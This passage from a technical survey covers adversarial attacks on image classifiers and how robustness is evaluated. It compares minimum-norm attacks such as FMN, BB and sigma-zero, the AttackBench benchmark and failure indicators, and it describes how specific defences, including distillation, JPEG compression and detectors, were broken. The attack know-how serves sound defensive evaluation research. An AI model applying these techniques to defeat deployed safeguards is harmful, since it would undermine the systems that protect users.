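γ(k) = γ_end + ½ · (γ_start − γ_end) · (1 + cos(πk/K))

If γ starts at 0.05 and ends at 0.0001, it is about 0.025 halfway through the run and 0.007 three quarters of the way through. The radius therefore changes in large steps while the attack searches for the boundary and in tiny steps as it refines the result.

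### Following the boundary from the other side

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced an earlier attack, usually called BB, that approaches the boundary from the opposite direction. It starts from a picture that the model already puts in another class, normally the nearest such picture in the data. A binary search of up to ten steps between this picture and the original finds a point on the boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the original.

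At each step, the attack solves a small optimisation problem to find the point closest to the original that has valid colours, lies on the boundary (again treated as flat) and is within a set distance of the current point. That distance is the only setting that needs tuning.

Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most reliable near the boundary, while an attack that starts at the original image may begin in a flat region and get stuck. Their results fit this. On the handwritten-digit network by Mądry and colleagues, the median l2 change was 1.15 for BB and 3.24 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On a defended network for small ImageNet pictures, accuracy at a fixed l-infinity limit was 42.5% under BB and 53.3% under PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, where the gradients are useful, the two attacks gave nearly equal accuracies of 57.0% and 57.1%.

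FMN can use a picture from another class but doesn't need one, and it replaces BB's optimisation problem with a simple projection. Pintor and colleagues compared the two attacks, along with FAB and others, on four networks for handwritten digits and three robust networks for CIFAR-10. They used 1,000 images per dataset and allowed each attack about 1,000 forward passes per run. The table gives the median size of the changes on two of the CIFAR-10 networks; smaller is better.

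| Norm and choice of settings | FAB | BB | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, best settings for each image | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| l-infinity, same settings for all images | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| l1, best settings for each image | 8.79 | 8.62 | 8.26 |
| l1, same settings for all images | 20.48 | 17.13 | 9.52 |

When the evaluator keeps the best of many runs on every image, the three attacks find perturbations of similar size. FMN's results worsen much less than the others' when the evaluator uses the same settings for every image, as most people do in practice. BB may have been at some disadvantage here, because Pintor and colleagues started it from a random image of another class instead of the nearest one.

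FMN was also faster per query under most norms. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, a query under the l-infinity norm took 25 milliseconds with FMN, 61 with BB and 85 with FAB. Under the l2 norm, FMN was no faster than DDN, the l2-only attack it builds on, which took 24 milliseconds.

FMN often needed 10 to 30 queries to get within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000. Pintor and colleagues write that it rarely needs more than 100 steps, but under the l1 norm it took 363 and 631 on two of the robust digit networks. It also found slightly larger perturbations than BB or DDN on some robust models. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images slow FMN's first steps, which is the problem BB was designed to avoid.

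### Tuning the attack automatically

FMN still has a fixed loss and settings that somebody has to choose. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) makes the loss, the optimiser and the rule for shrinking the steps interchangeable, which gives 12 combinations. For each combination, a program tries 32 groups of settings on the model under test. The first eight are spread over the possible range. The program then picks the next 24 using a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation size for untried settings.

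Mura and colleagues tuned the FMN attack on one set of images and tested it on 1,000 others, for nine robust CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models. At the standard l-infinity limit, tuned FMN reduced accuracy more than APGD did on seven of the CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models. They compared it only with APGD, run without random starts, so the results don't show that tuned FMN beats AutoAttack.

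A tuned run took about 5 seconds, while APGD took about 20 to find minimum perturbation sizes by repeatedly halving the limit. But tuning a single combination first took 263 seconds, so tuning all 12 would take close to an hour, and the evaluator has to repeat this for every new model. It is faster to start with the combination that did best on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models, which is close to the original FMN but uses the DLR loss from AutoAttack.

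### Changing as few values as possible

The l0 norm gives a gradient attack nothing to follow, because changing a value by a little or a lot counts as one either way. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 to one value adds 0.996 to this sum, while a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The attack lowers this sum and the correct class's lead by gradient descent. Gradient descent alone would leave many tiny changes, each of which adds 1 to the true norm, so after every step the attack sets all changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image is misclassified, so that the attack changes fewer values, and falls while it is classified correctly.

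Cinà, Villani and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other attacks on 18 models and reported that it succeeded more often, changed fewer values and took less time.

### Giving every attack the same number of queries

Each new attack is published with an experiment in which it beats older ones, but these experiments use different models, code and amounts of computation. An attack that restarts five times has an advantage over one that runs once. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) therefore limits every attack to 2,000 queries per image. Forward and backward passes count separately, so a simple gradient attack can run for up to 1,000 steps.

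A wrapper around the model enforces the limit without changes to the attacks' code. It counts the passes and, once an attack has used them up, returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so further steps achieve nothing. It also saves the best adversarial example seen so far, because some attack programs return the last one instead.

Attacks built for one perturbation size need an extra search to find the smallest size at which they succeed. Under the l-infinity norm, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles the size while the attack fails or halves it while the attack succeeds. Once the search has found a size that works and one that doesn't, it narrows the gap between them. The ten rounds share a total of 2,000 queries.

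The comparison covered 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and from the inventors' own code. All 102 ran on five CIFAR-10 models, and 35 also ran on four ImageNet models.

### The optimality index

To score an attack over the whole curve, Cinà and colleagues compare it with an imaginary best attack. For each image, this best attack gets the smallest change that any attack in the pool found. Let ε₀ be the size at which its curve reaches zero, and let A be the area under a robustness curve between 0 and ε₀. With ρ for the accuracy on unaltered images, the optimality index of an attack is

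(ρ · ε₀ − A of the attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − A of the best attack)

An attack scores 0 if it finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ and 1 if it matches the best result on every image. The overall score is the average across models.

Suppose the model classifies four images correctly and ε₀ is 8. The smallest perturbation sizes in the pool are 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the attack under test finds 2, 4, 6 and 10. The area under each curve is the average size, with anything above 8 counted as 8, so it is 5 for the attack and 4.5 for the pool's best sizes. The index is (8 − 5)/(8 − 4.5), or about 86%.

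This average is sensitive to the hardest image. If the smallest change for the fourth image had been 80 instead of 8, with the other three unchanged, the same attack would score 99%. Several attacks in these comparisons score above 99%, and a gap of a few tenths of a point between them can still matter at the perturbation sizes an evaluator cares about.

### What the equal budget showed

No attack led under every norm. σ-zero was best for l0, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10, where FMN scored 85.3%. For l2, DDN and APGD tied at 92.9%. Surprisingly, two versions of APGD led for l-infinity on CIFAR-10, at 97.6% and 97.5%, even though APGD works at a fixed size and also had to use queries to search over sizes. FMN wasn't among the top five there, though it came third on ImageNet. AttackBench and FMN share several authors, who had no reason to favour this result.

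Attacks that make the same number of queries can take different amounts of time. On CIFAR-10, the leading version of APGD took 626 seconds, while PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack that scored 90.8%, took 285 seconds.

Nearly all the best attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and none of them use a fixed step size.

BB came last under l-infinity, with 32%. Even with no limit on the change, it produced an adversarial example for only 43% of images, when a working attack should manage 100%, so the low score is weak evidence against the method. Pintor and colleagues got results close to FMN's with BB from the same library, but they supplied a starting picture from another class for each image, which is a likely cause of the difference.

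### One attack, several results

Implementations of the same attack differed widely in strength. APGD for the l1 norm scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its inventors' version and about 26% in the version from ART, a widely used library. ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, and the repeated starts used up the queries before the search could reach smaller perturbation sizes. The extra starts might well have helped with a larger query budget, so the low score reflects a mismatch between ART's default settings and the budget more than a bug.

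On ImageNet, the inventors' own version of the attack did badly. Under l-infinity it scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss.

Some versions of FAB and of the Carlini-Wagner attack double the number of backward passes by computing two gradients separately instead of one combined gradient. The original BB code crashes if any image lacks a misclassified starting point, and one library's version of FMN crashes under the l0 norm.

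An evaluator who reports only "APGD, 100 steps" therefore leaves out information that can change the result by more than half the scale. The report should also state the library, its version, the loss and the number of restarts.

### Building a set of attacks for a fixed budget

Even the best single attack fails on some images that another attack breaks, so it helps to run several and keep the smallest change found for each image. Giving every attack the same number of queries is wasteful when some stop improving after 100. Scionis and colleagues study how to divide a fixed total number of queries among the attacks.

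They used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They built the sets of attacks on 17 models and kept 13 for testing. The pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that adjusts its radius during the run as FMN does. Each attack could also aim at one of the nine most likely wrong classes or, where its design allowed, start from five random points. No run could use more than 1,000 queries.

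The selection begins with an empty set. At each round, the program considers raising any attack's allocation to a higher multiple of 100, and calculates

gain = increase in the average optimality index / queries added

The program makes the change with the highest gain per query and repeats until the budget runs out or no change helps. For example, if 400 more queries for one attack would raise the index by 1 point and 100 more for another would raise it by 0.4, the program picks the second. This greedy rule is quick, but it doesn't guarantee the best possible set.

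Scionis and colleagues used budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The table shows the program's results for l-infinity at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Attack | Queries, 4,000 set | Queries, 12,000 set |
|---|---|---|
| FMN, one run | 800 | 1,000 |
| New APGD with DLR loss, including restarts | 2,400 | 4,300 |
| New APGD with cross-entropy, including restarts and targeted runs | 800 | 3,200 |
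| PDPGD, including restarts | 0 | 3,500 |

Each larger set contains the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same runs later. For l2, the program never chose DDN, which had shared first place in AttackBench. The two results are compatible because the models and the pool were different, and because an attack that is strong by itself can still add little to a set.

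The sets worked about as well on the 13 new models as on the 17 used to build them. The average index differed by less than 0.4 points.

### How the sets compare with AutoAttack

The results against AutoAttack are mixed. The table shows how many of the 13 held-out models the set matched or beat AutoAttack on. The "standard size" is the perturbation size that evaluators normally use with AutoAttack for that norm and dataset, such as 8/255 for l-infinity on CIFAR-10.

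| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | Standard size: 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| l2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| l-infinity | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

For l2, even the attack set with the smallest query budget did at least as well as AutoAttack on every model at the standard perturbation size. With 12,000 queries, the set lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. For l1, the set needs the larger query budgets.

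For l-infinity, the norm that most published evaluations use, AutoAttack remains the better choice at the standard perturbation size. The set did at least as well in five cases, but four were ties, including one where both methods reduced accuracy to 0%. The set won the fifth by 0.2 points, or two images. AutoAttack's advantage was also small, averaging 0.2 points. The largest gap was 0.9 points, on an ImageNet model whose accuracy fell to 32.2% under AutoAttack and 33.1% under the set.

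On that model, AutoAttack averaged 3,244 queries per image because it stops attacking an image once it succeeds. The set used nearly four times as many queries and did worse at that size, but it also produced the rest of the curve, whereas AutoAttack would need a new run for each additional point.

Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve because AutoAttack doesn't return minimum perturbation sizes. They ran it at ten sizes per model and joined the results with straight lines. Under l-infinity, the whole-curve scores often differ by only one or two tenths of a point, so interpolation error could plausibly decide some of those comparisons. The l2 gaps are larger, up to almost five points on one ImageNet model.

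### Rankings that depend on the perturbation size

A curve is worth computing only if it can change the conclusion drawn from a single perturbation size. To test this, Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at each of ten sizes. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places somewhere in the range, and under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

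These counts slightly overstate the practical problem, because many models have similar accuracy at very small or very large perturbation sizes, and a difference of a few images can then move a model several places in the ranking. Under l-infinity, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that changed order above the standard size.

But some of the reversals are large. With changes measured in l2, one CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity changes kept 71.1% accuracy at the standard size of 0.5, while another trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity changes together kept 58.9%. At larger sizes, the second network is more accurate. Anyone who expects an attacker to make larger changes should therefore prefer the second network, even though it is 12 points behind at the standard size.

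Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing a perturbation size by dividing the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary best defence. For each image, this best defence has the largest minimum change found on any model in the group. The two networks score almost the same, at 59.5% and 60.4%. The score is convenient for a leaderboard, but it can't replace the curve because it doesn't show what matters to the buyer, that one network is better against small changes and the other against large ones.

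The norm affects the ranking even more than the perturbation size does. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first of 20 under l-infinity was 14th under l1 and 16th under l2. A model trained against l1 perturbations ranked first under l1, third under l2 and 16th under l-infinity.

### Rejecting a weak defence early

The nested sets also save work when a team is comparing many candidates. More queries can never increase the smallest change found for an image, so a model's measured curve can't rise as testing continues. If a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the team can skip the candidate's remaining 8,000 queries, because they can't raise its curve.

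In an l-infinity example on CIFAR-10 from Scionis and colleagues, the established model kept 66.7% accuracy at 8/255 after the full 12,000 queries, while the candidate was down to 36.0% after 4,000. The candidate's curve was also lower at every other size, so the team can drop it after a third of the queries. If eight of ten candidates fail this way, testing all ten takes 8 × 4,000 + 2 × 12,000 = 56,000 queries per image instead of 120,000.

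The rule can only reject a candidate. A candidate whose early curve is above the rival's may still drop below it, so it needs the full test before anybody can call it better. The rival's curve is also only an upper bound, since a new attack could lower it. Scionis and colleagues conclude that the candidate in their example is less robust at every size, but strictly it is only less robust than the rival appears to be. Here the gap is 30 points, and AutoAttack nearly reproduces the two models' figures, at 66.5% and 35.5%, so a new attack is unlikely to reverse the ranking, though that risk would be serious if the gap were one point.

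### The best of a pool is not the truth

The optimality index measures how close an attack comes to the best result in the pool, so a score of 99.6% doesn't show that the attack has almost reached the true minimum. If every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial example, the miss doesn't affect the index. The exact calculations on small networks show that even good gradient attacks can miss the true minimum by a wide margin. Adding a stronger attack to the pool would also lower the scores of all the others, even though their results would be unchanged.

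The risk is greater here because the attacks resemble one another. Scionis and colleagues included only gradient-based white-box attacks, and they acknowledge that the sets can't faithfully test a defence that obscures its gradients or contains steps that have no gradient. Random restarts and different losses help with some of these defences, but a defence that leaves no usable gradient can make every attack in the pool fail. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

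Black-box attacks would also fit into this scheme, which needs only the size of the smallest change that each attack finds for each image. Until someone adds them, an evaluator who uses these sets on an unfamiliar defence should also run a gradient-free attack. The 12,000 queries don't include those needed to build the sets. An attack with all its restarts and target classes takes up to 15,000 queries per image on every model used for selection, although other evaluators can reuse the published sets without repeating this step.

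## Diagnosing a failed attack from its own record

Comparing attacks shows which one is strongest on a given model, but not why the others failed. The reason is often in the data a gradient attack produces as it runs. Each step yields a gradient, a loss and a new version of the image, but attack software usually returns only one image. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues keep the whole record and automatically test it for six known faults, each with its own indicator and fix.

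Pintor and colleagues describe a general gradient attack that chooses a starting point, swaps the model for a substitute if the real one has no usable gradient, takes a series of gradient steps, projects each result back into the allowed region, and returns the best image found. Each of the six faults spoils one of these operations. In their formulation, the attack minimises a loss, so a lower loss is better for the attacker.

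### Faults in the loss

The alarm for unavailable gradients goes off if the gradient at the input is exactly zero or if computing it fails with an error. The usual fix is BPDA, which replaces the problematic part of the model with a simple function on the backward pass. If the problem is numerical, computing the loss from the logits instead of the probabilities may be enough.

This fault still occurs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on networks that read voting ballots. Some of the networks were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, and a modified DLR loss overcame the problem.

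A gradient can also exist but be useless, because the loss jumps up and down around the input. To detect this, the evaluator draws s random points very close to the input x and measures how much the loss varies:

V(x) = min( (1/s) · Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀| , 1 )

L₀ is the loss at x and Lᵢ the loss at the i-th neighbour. Pintor and colleagues use 100 neighbours within a distance of 0.001, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The alarm for unstable predictions goes off if V is 10% or more. Suppose the loss at the input is 2.0 and four neighbours have losses of 2.1, 1.9, 2.6 and 1.4. The relative differences are 5%, 5%, 30% and 30%, so V is 17.5% and the alarm goes off.

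The fix is EOT, which averages the loss over many random draws. If the defence is random, the draws come from the defence's own randomness. If the model is deterministic but its loss is jagged, the evaluator adds random noise to the input and averages over the noise.

The 10% threshold leaves some margin. Of the nine models in the main experiment, the two with noisy losses had average V values of 41% and 100%, and none of the others exceeded about 3%. The paper's text describes drawing the neighbours from a ball of radius 0.001, but its pseudo-code uses a cube with sides of 0.001. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a typical point in the cube is 16 times as far from the input as one in the ball, so a rebuilt check can give different values depending on which version it follows.

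### Faults in the run

Some attacks find an adversarial example but still report a failure, because the loss can rise again afterward and the program returns the last image instead of the best one. The silent success alarm goes off if the final image doesn't fool the model but an earlier one did. A small wrapper around the attack can fix this automatically by returning the best image.

Other attacks stop too early. To detect this, the evaluator records the lowest loss found up to each step, written L̂, and calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last k of n steps:

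D(x) = |L̂(n) − L̂(n−k)| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

Pintor and colleagues set k to 10, and the incomplete optimisation alarm goes off if D is 1% or more. Suppose the best loss starts at 5.0, reaches 1.2 after 90 steps and 1.0 after 100. The last ten steps account for 0.2 of the total improvement of 4.0, so D is 5% and the attack needed longer. The fix is to increase the number of steps or the step size.

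This check detects the same fault as doubling the number of steps, but doesn't need a second run. It also misses attacks that get stuck early, because their loss is flat at the end and D is close to zero.

The transfer failure alarm applies when the evaluator runs the attack on a substitute model, for example one that leaves out a detector or a step with no gradient. It goes off if the attack fools the substitute but not the real target, which means the attack was not fully adapted to the defence. The evaluator can fix this by using a loss, and if necessary a better substitute, that accounts for every part of the defence.

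### Removing the limit on the perturbation

For the sixth check, the evaluator runs the attack with no limit on the size of the change. An adversarial example must then exist, because the attacker could turn the image into a picture of something else. If the attack still fails, it has probably got stuck in a flat region or a poor local minimum. Pintor and colleagues call this unconstrained attack failure, and they fix it by changing the loss so that the attack avoids such regions.

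Carlini and colleagues recommended this test in their 2019 guide, and Pintor and colleagues later made it part of a procedure that also narrows down the cause.

### The order of checks and repairs

The order matters because running a full attack is pointless while the gradients are useless.

1. Choose the attack, its settings, the model and the test inputs.
2. Check for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on a small random subset, and repair either fault if even one input sets off its alarm.
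3. Run the attack on all the inputs.
4. Check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, make the repairs, and repeat the attack on the affected inputs.
5. If the attack still fails and no alarm explains it, remove the limit on a small subset, and change the loss if the attack fails on any input.

The checks require little computation. With 100 test images and 100 steps, the attack needs 20,000 passes through the network. On a subset of ten images, the first two checks together need about 1,000 passes and the unconstrained attack needs 2,000. With 10,000 test images, these 3,000 extra passes would increase the total by less than 0.2%. Checking for silent success and incomplete optimisation takes almost no extra computation, since the attack already computes the labels and losses needed.

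However, a small subset can miss a rare fault. A fault that affects 10% of images has a 65% chance of appearing at least once among ten random images, and one that affects 5% has a 40% chance.

A program can return the best image or add more steps without supervision. Pintor and colleagues say that changing the loss to suit a defence or to escape a poor local minimum is hard to automate. In these two cases, the evaluator learns from an alarm that something is wrong, but an expert still has to design the new attack.

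### Nine models, before and after repair

Pintor and colleagues repeated earlier evaluations of seven defences, using 100 test inputs per model. They knew that six of these evaluations were wrong and wanted to see whether the alarms would have detected the errors. They also tested two models whose evaluations they considered sound, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

In the table, percentages beside an alarm are shares of the 100 inputs, and fractions are out of the subset of ten. The APGD column gives the lower result from two versions of that attack, one using cross-entropy loss and the other DLR loss.

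| Model | Alarms during the original attack | Original accuracy | APGD | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradients; unconstrained failure (10/10) | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | unstable predictions (10/10); silent success (23%); incomplete optimisation (11%); unconstrained failure (4/10) | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | unstable predictions (10/10); silent success (33%); incomplete optimisation (90%) | 32% | 12% | 0% |
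| Ensemble diversity | incomplete optimisation (100%); unconstrained failure (3/10) | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | transfer failure (78%) | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | incomplete optimisation (74%); transfer failure (6%); unconstrained failure (8/10) | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Detector by Sotgiu and colleagues | incomplete optimisation (100%); unconstrained failure (10/10) | 75% | 2% | 3% |
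| Ordinary network | none | 0% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | none | 48% | – | – |

Sampling error can't explain drops this large, even with only 100 inputs. All seven flawed evaluations set off at least one alarm, and neither of the sound ones did.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. An attack that reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% has not failed, so only the adversarially trained network tests whether the alarms stay off for a model that withstands a working attack. An Android malware detector provides a second test. It is a linear model, so its gradient is the same everywhere and easy for an attack to follow. With five changes allowed per app, the detector kept 58% accuracy and set off no alarm. Pintor and colleagues also chose their alarm thresholds by looking at the nine models in the table, and deliberately set them low because they considered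 a missed fault worse than a false alarm.

### Ensemble diversity in detail

Pang and colleagues combined several networks and trained them with an extra term that encourages them to differ. The original evaluation used PGD with a step size of 0.003, a limit of 0.031 and only ten steps, and the model kept 48% accuracy.

Each colour value could therefore move at most 10 × 0.003 = 0.030 from its start. A run from the original image would have fallen just short of the limit even if the gradient had kept the same sign at every step. If the sign changed for a single step, the value ended up no more than 0.024 from its start.

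The incomplete optimisation alarm went off on all 100 inputs. The check measures D, the share of the improvement that came in the last ten steps. This attack ran for only ten steps, so D is 100% whenever the loss falls at all. The alarm was right, but it would also have gone off for a ten-step attack that had already converged.

The unconstrained attack failed on three of the ten inputs in the subset. This alarm had the same cause. Removing a limit of 0.031 makes little difference to an attack that can move each value by only 0.030. An evaluator who saw only this alarm might have spent days designing a new loss, when the attack just needed more steps. The protocol avoids this mistake by checking convergence first.

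Pintor and colleagues kept the same kind of attack but raised the number of steps to 100. The steps could now add up to a change of 0.300 in each colour value, nearly ten times the limit, so projection, rather than the number of steps, now limited the change. Robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues had broken the defence in the same way in 2020. APGD also reduced robust accuracy to 0% with either loss, because it adjusts its own step size.

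### What went wrong with the other defences

Defensive distillation trains a network so that its last layer saturates, which makes the gradient vanish numerically. Computing the loss from the logits reduced accuracy under attack from 95% to 1%. APGD with cross-entropy had the same problem and left accuracy at 99%. The paper gives the perturbation limit for these digit images as 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another. A limit of 0.5 allows an attack to turn every digit uniform grey, so at that limit an accuracy of 95% would have been enough to show that the attack was broken.

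The output of Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all defence changes in jumps. To attack it, Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, ran the attack for longer and returned the best image. Accuracy fell from 67% to 9%, but two alarms still went off on some inputs, so a better attack may exist. Still, the 9% is roughly in line with the 7.40% accuracy that Square Attack had left on a network with this defence.

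The input transformations defence changes each image at random before classifying it. The repaired attack used 200 random draws per step, ran for more steps and had a corrected return value. These repairs require much more computation than the checks, because every draw needs its own gradient.

JPEG compression has no useful derivative, so a direct attack produced an error, and the model kept 85% accuracy. The evaluators then used DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, on the network without compression and transferred the results to the full model. Accuracy fell to 74%, because compression can easily undo a change that stops just past the decision boundary. With BPDA and a version of PGD that makes the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 1%. The tested model also had a second defence, a layer designed to mislead anyone trying to copy the network, so these figures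 don't apply to JPEG compression alone.

The original evaluations of both detectors used PGD with the raw gradient instead of its sign, so tiny gradients produced tiny steps. For the detector by Yu and colleagues, using the sign and increasing the number of steps from 50 to 100 cut accuracy from 77% to 1%. The original defence has several detectors, but Pintor and colleagues tested only one.

Nobody had previously broken the detector by Sotgiu and colleagues, which adds a "rejected" class to the classifier's output. The attack kept getting stuck in that class. With more steps and a loss that steers away from the rejected class, accuracy fell from 75% to 3%. This is the strongest evidence for the method because the indicators exposed an error that was not already known. Sotgiu and several of the detector's other inventors also worked on the indicators, so they were correcting their own evaluation.

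On four of the seven defences, APGD came within two points of the repaired attack or did slightly better, without any diagnosis. An evaluator would have had to run it with both the cross-entropy and DLR losses, though, because cross-entropy failed on distillation and DLR left 68% robust accuracy on the detector by Yu and colleagues. The repairs made a large difference on the other three defences, which have noisy losses or a component with no gradient, but the checks also flagged APGD on all three. An evaluator can therefore start with both versions of APGD and apply the same checks to them.

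### The bug in four attack libraries

While building the silent success check, Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used Python libraries returned the last image instead of the best one. The affected versions were CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. AutoAttack has a related fault that had spoiled several tests of test-time defences. By default, it returns the original image after a failure.

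On the k-winners-take-all network, the attack found adversarial examples for 23 of the 100 inputs but did not return them. Returning them would have reduced the measured accuracy from 67% to 44% without any extra steps. An attack on MalConv, a detector of Windows malware, failed in the same way for 12 of 100 programs.

Pintor and colleagues say that every defence tested with these libraries needs to be re-evaluated once the bug is fixed, but that may be more than necessary. In the main experiment, only the two defences with noisy losses triggered the silent success alarm. On a smooth loss, an attack that has crossed the decision boundary usually keeps going in the same direction, so the last image is the best or close to it. Defences that are random or have jagged losses should be re-evaluated first.

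To test any version of a library for this bug, an evaluator can run the library's PGD on a model with a noisy loss, record the predicted label at every step, and count the inputs for which an earlier image fooled the model but the returned one doesn't. If the model is deterministic, the count should be zero. An image may fool a randomized model once by chance, so the evaluator should classify the saved image several times before counting it as a success.

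A wrapper that saves the best image, like the one in AttackBench, makes the bug harmless. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which also presents AttackBench, warns that inconsistent tests can create a false sense of security just as regulations such as the European AI Act begin to require high-risk systems to be robust. AttackBench's public leaderboard lists the best-performing implementations.

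### Six robust models that set off the last alarm

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six models from leading conferences, five of them listed on RobustBench. All six models set off the last alarm but none of the first five.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 8/255, cross-entropy / DLR | Unconstrained attack failed, cross-entropy / DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 90% / 90% | 10/10 / 10/10 |
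| Carmon and colleagues | 59% / 55% | 4/10 / 3/10 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 62% / 57% | 4/10 / 4/10 |
| Wu and colleagues | 62% / 59% | 4/10 / 3/10 |
| Ding and colleagues | 47% / 49% | 2/10 / 2/10 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 64% / 65% | 4/10 / 5/10 |

They concluded that all of these evaluations are unreliable and that adaptive attacks would make them more trustworthy. The alarm does show that APGD got stuck on some images, since adversarial examples must exist when the perturbation size has no limit. If APGD failed on about 30% of all images because it got stuck, we would learn very little from the attack about more than half of the 55% that survived on the network by Carmon and colleagues.

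An attack that gets stuck far from the original image can still work well close to it. Without a limit on perturbation size, it may move into a flat region that it could never reach at 8/255. To find out whether the robust accuracy is wrong, an evaluator needs attacks that fail in different ways.

AutoAttack provides such a set. Of the 10,000 images tested on the network by Carmon and colleagues, its three other attacks broke only one that APGD with DLR had missed. RobustBench has tested the four other listed models with the same set. For these five models, the alarm is correct about the unconstrained attack but is probably a false warning about robust accuracy at 8/255.

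The model by Stutz and colleagues scored 90% robust accuracy, far above the 66.58% of the best comparable network on RobustBench in October 2021, and the unconstrained attack failed on every input. An evaluator should not believe the 90% figure until an attack designed for the model has also failed.

Robust models don't always set off this alarm. The adversarially trained network in the main experiment didn't, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports the same for models that judge how similar two pictures look. The attack reduced those models' robustness to zero once the perturbations were large enough. More steps made little difference at the usual perturbation size, and Square Attack did no better than the gradient attacks. The three checks together are much more convincing than any one of them alone.

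The number of inputs that fail matters more than whether the protocol reports a fault. It reports one if at least one input in ten fails, so it treats the model by Ding and colleagues, with two failures, the same as the model by Stutz and colleagues, with ten.

### Transfer attacks as a cross-check

If the target's gradients are suspect, an evaluator can compute the attack on a substitute (surrogate) model and try the result on the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) explains when this works.

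They measure how much the attack raises the target's loss on the correct label. For a small change under the l2 norm, the loss is roughly a straight slope. The attacker moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient ∇ℓ̂, while the target's own gradient is ∇ℓ. The rise in the target's loss is then approximately

ε · S · R, with S = ‖∇ℓ‖ and R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ · ‖∇ℓ‖)

S is the size of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to any attack. R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

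For example, suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), so S is 5. A white-box attack with ε = 1 raises the loss by 5. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) has R = 24/25, and its attack raises the loss by 4.8. A surrogate with gradient (4, −3) has R = 0, and its attack does not raise the loss.

The third factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss. Demontis and colleagues define it as the variance of the loss at a given point when somebody retrains the surrogate on different samples of the same kind of data:

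V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

If V is large, the attack may exploit an accident of one particular training set, and the target is unlikely to share it.

The experiments used handwritten eights and nines and six kinds of model, including support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. Each kind had a simple, strongly regularised version and a more complex one. The surrogates were trained on different images from the targets. Attacks from simple surrogates transferred better on average, even with a fifth of the training data, and surrogates with a more variable loss did worse. The closer the surrogate's gradient was in direction to the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to being as effective as a white-box one. Experiments on Android malware confirmed the main findings.

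The random forests show why the cross-check is useful. They have no gradient, so PGD can't attack them directly, yet attacks computed on other models caused them to misclassify slightly changed inputs. One tree labelled a digit as an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much harder to evade in the malware test, where the attack changed only a few features.

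This suggests using a smooth, strongly regularised surrogate and the full perturbation size. Demontis and colleagues recommend attacks that make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer, because an example just past one model's decision boundary may not be past another's. Minimum-norm attacks such as FMN give a good robustness curve for the model they attack, but their images are a poor choice for transfer.

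The formula assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the whole distance ε, but this assumption fails for the defences that most need a cross-check. If a defence rounds its input, S is zero at the original image, so the formula predicts that no attack will work, although a larger change would. The evaluator also can't measure R reliably for such a defence, because the target's gradient is meaningless. The experiments used small models, so the results are more useful for choosing a surrogate than for predicting success on a large network.

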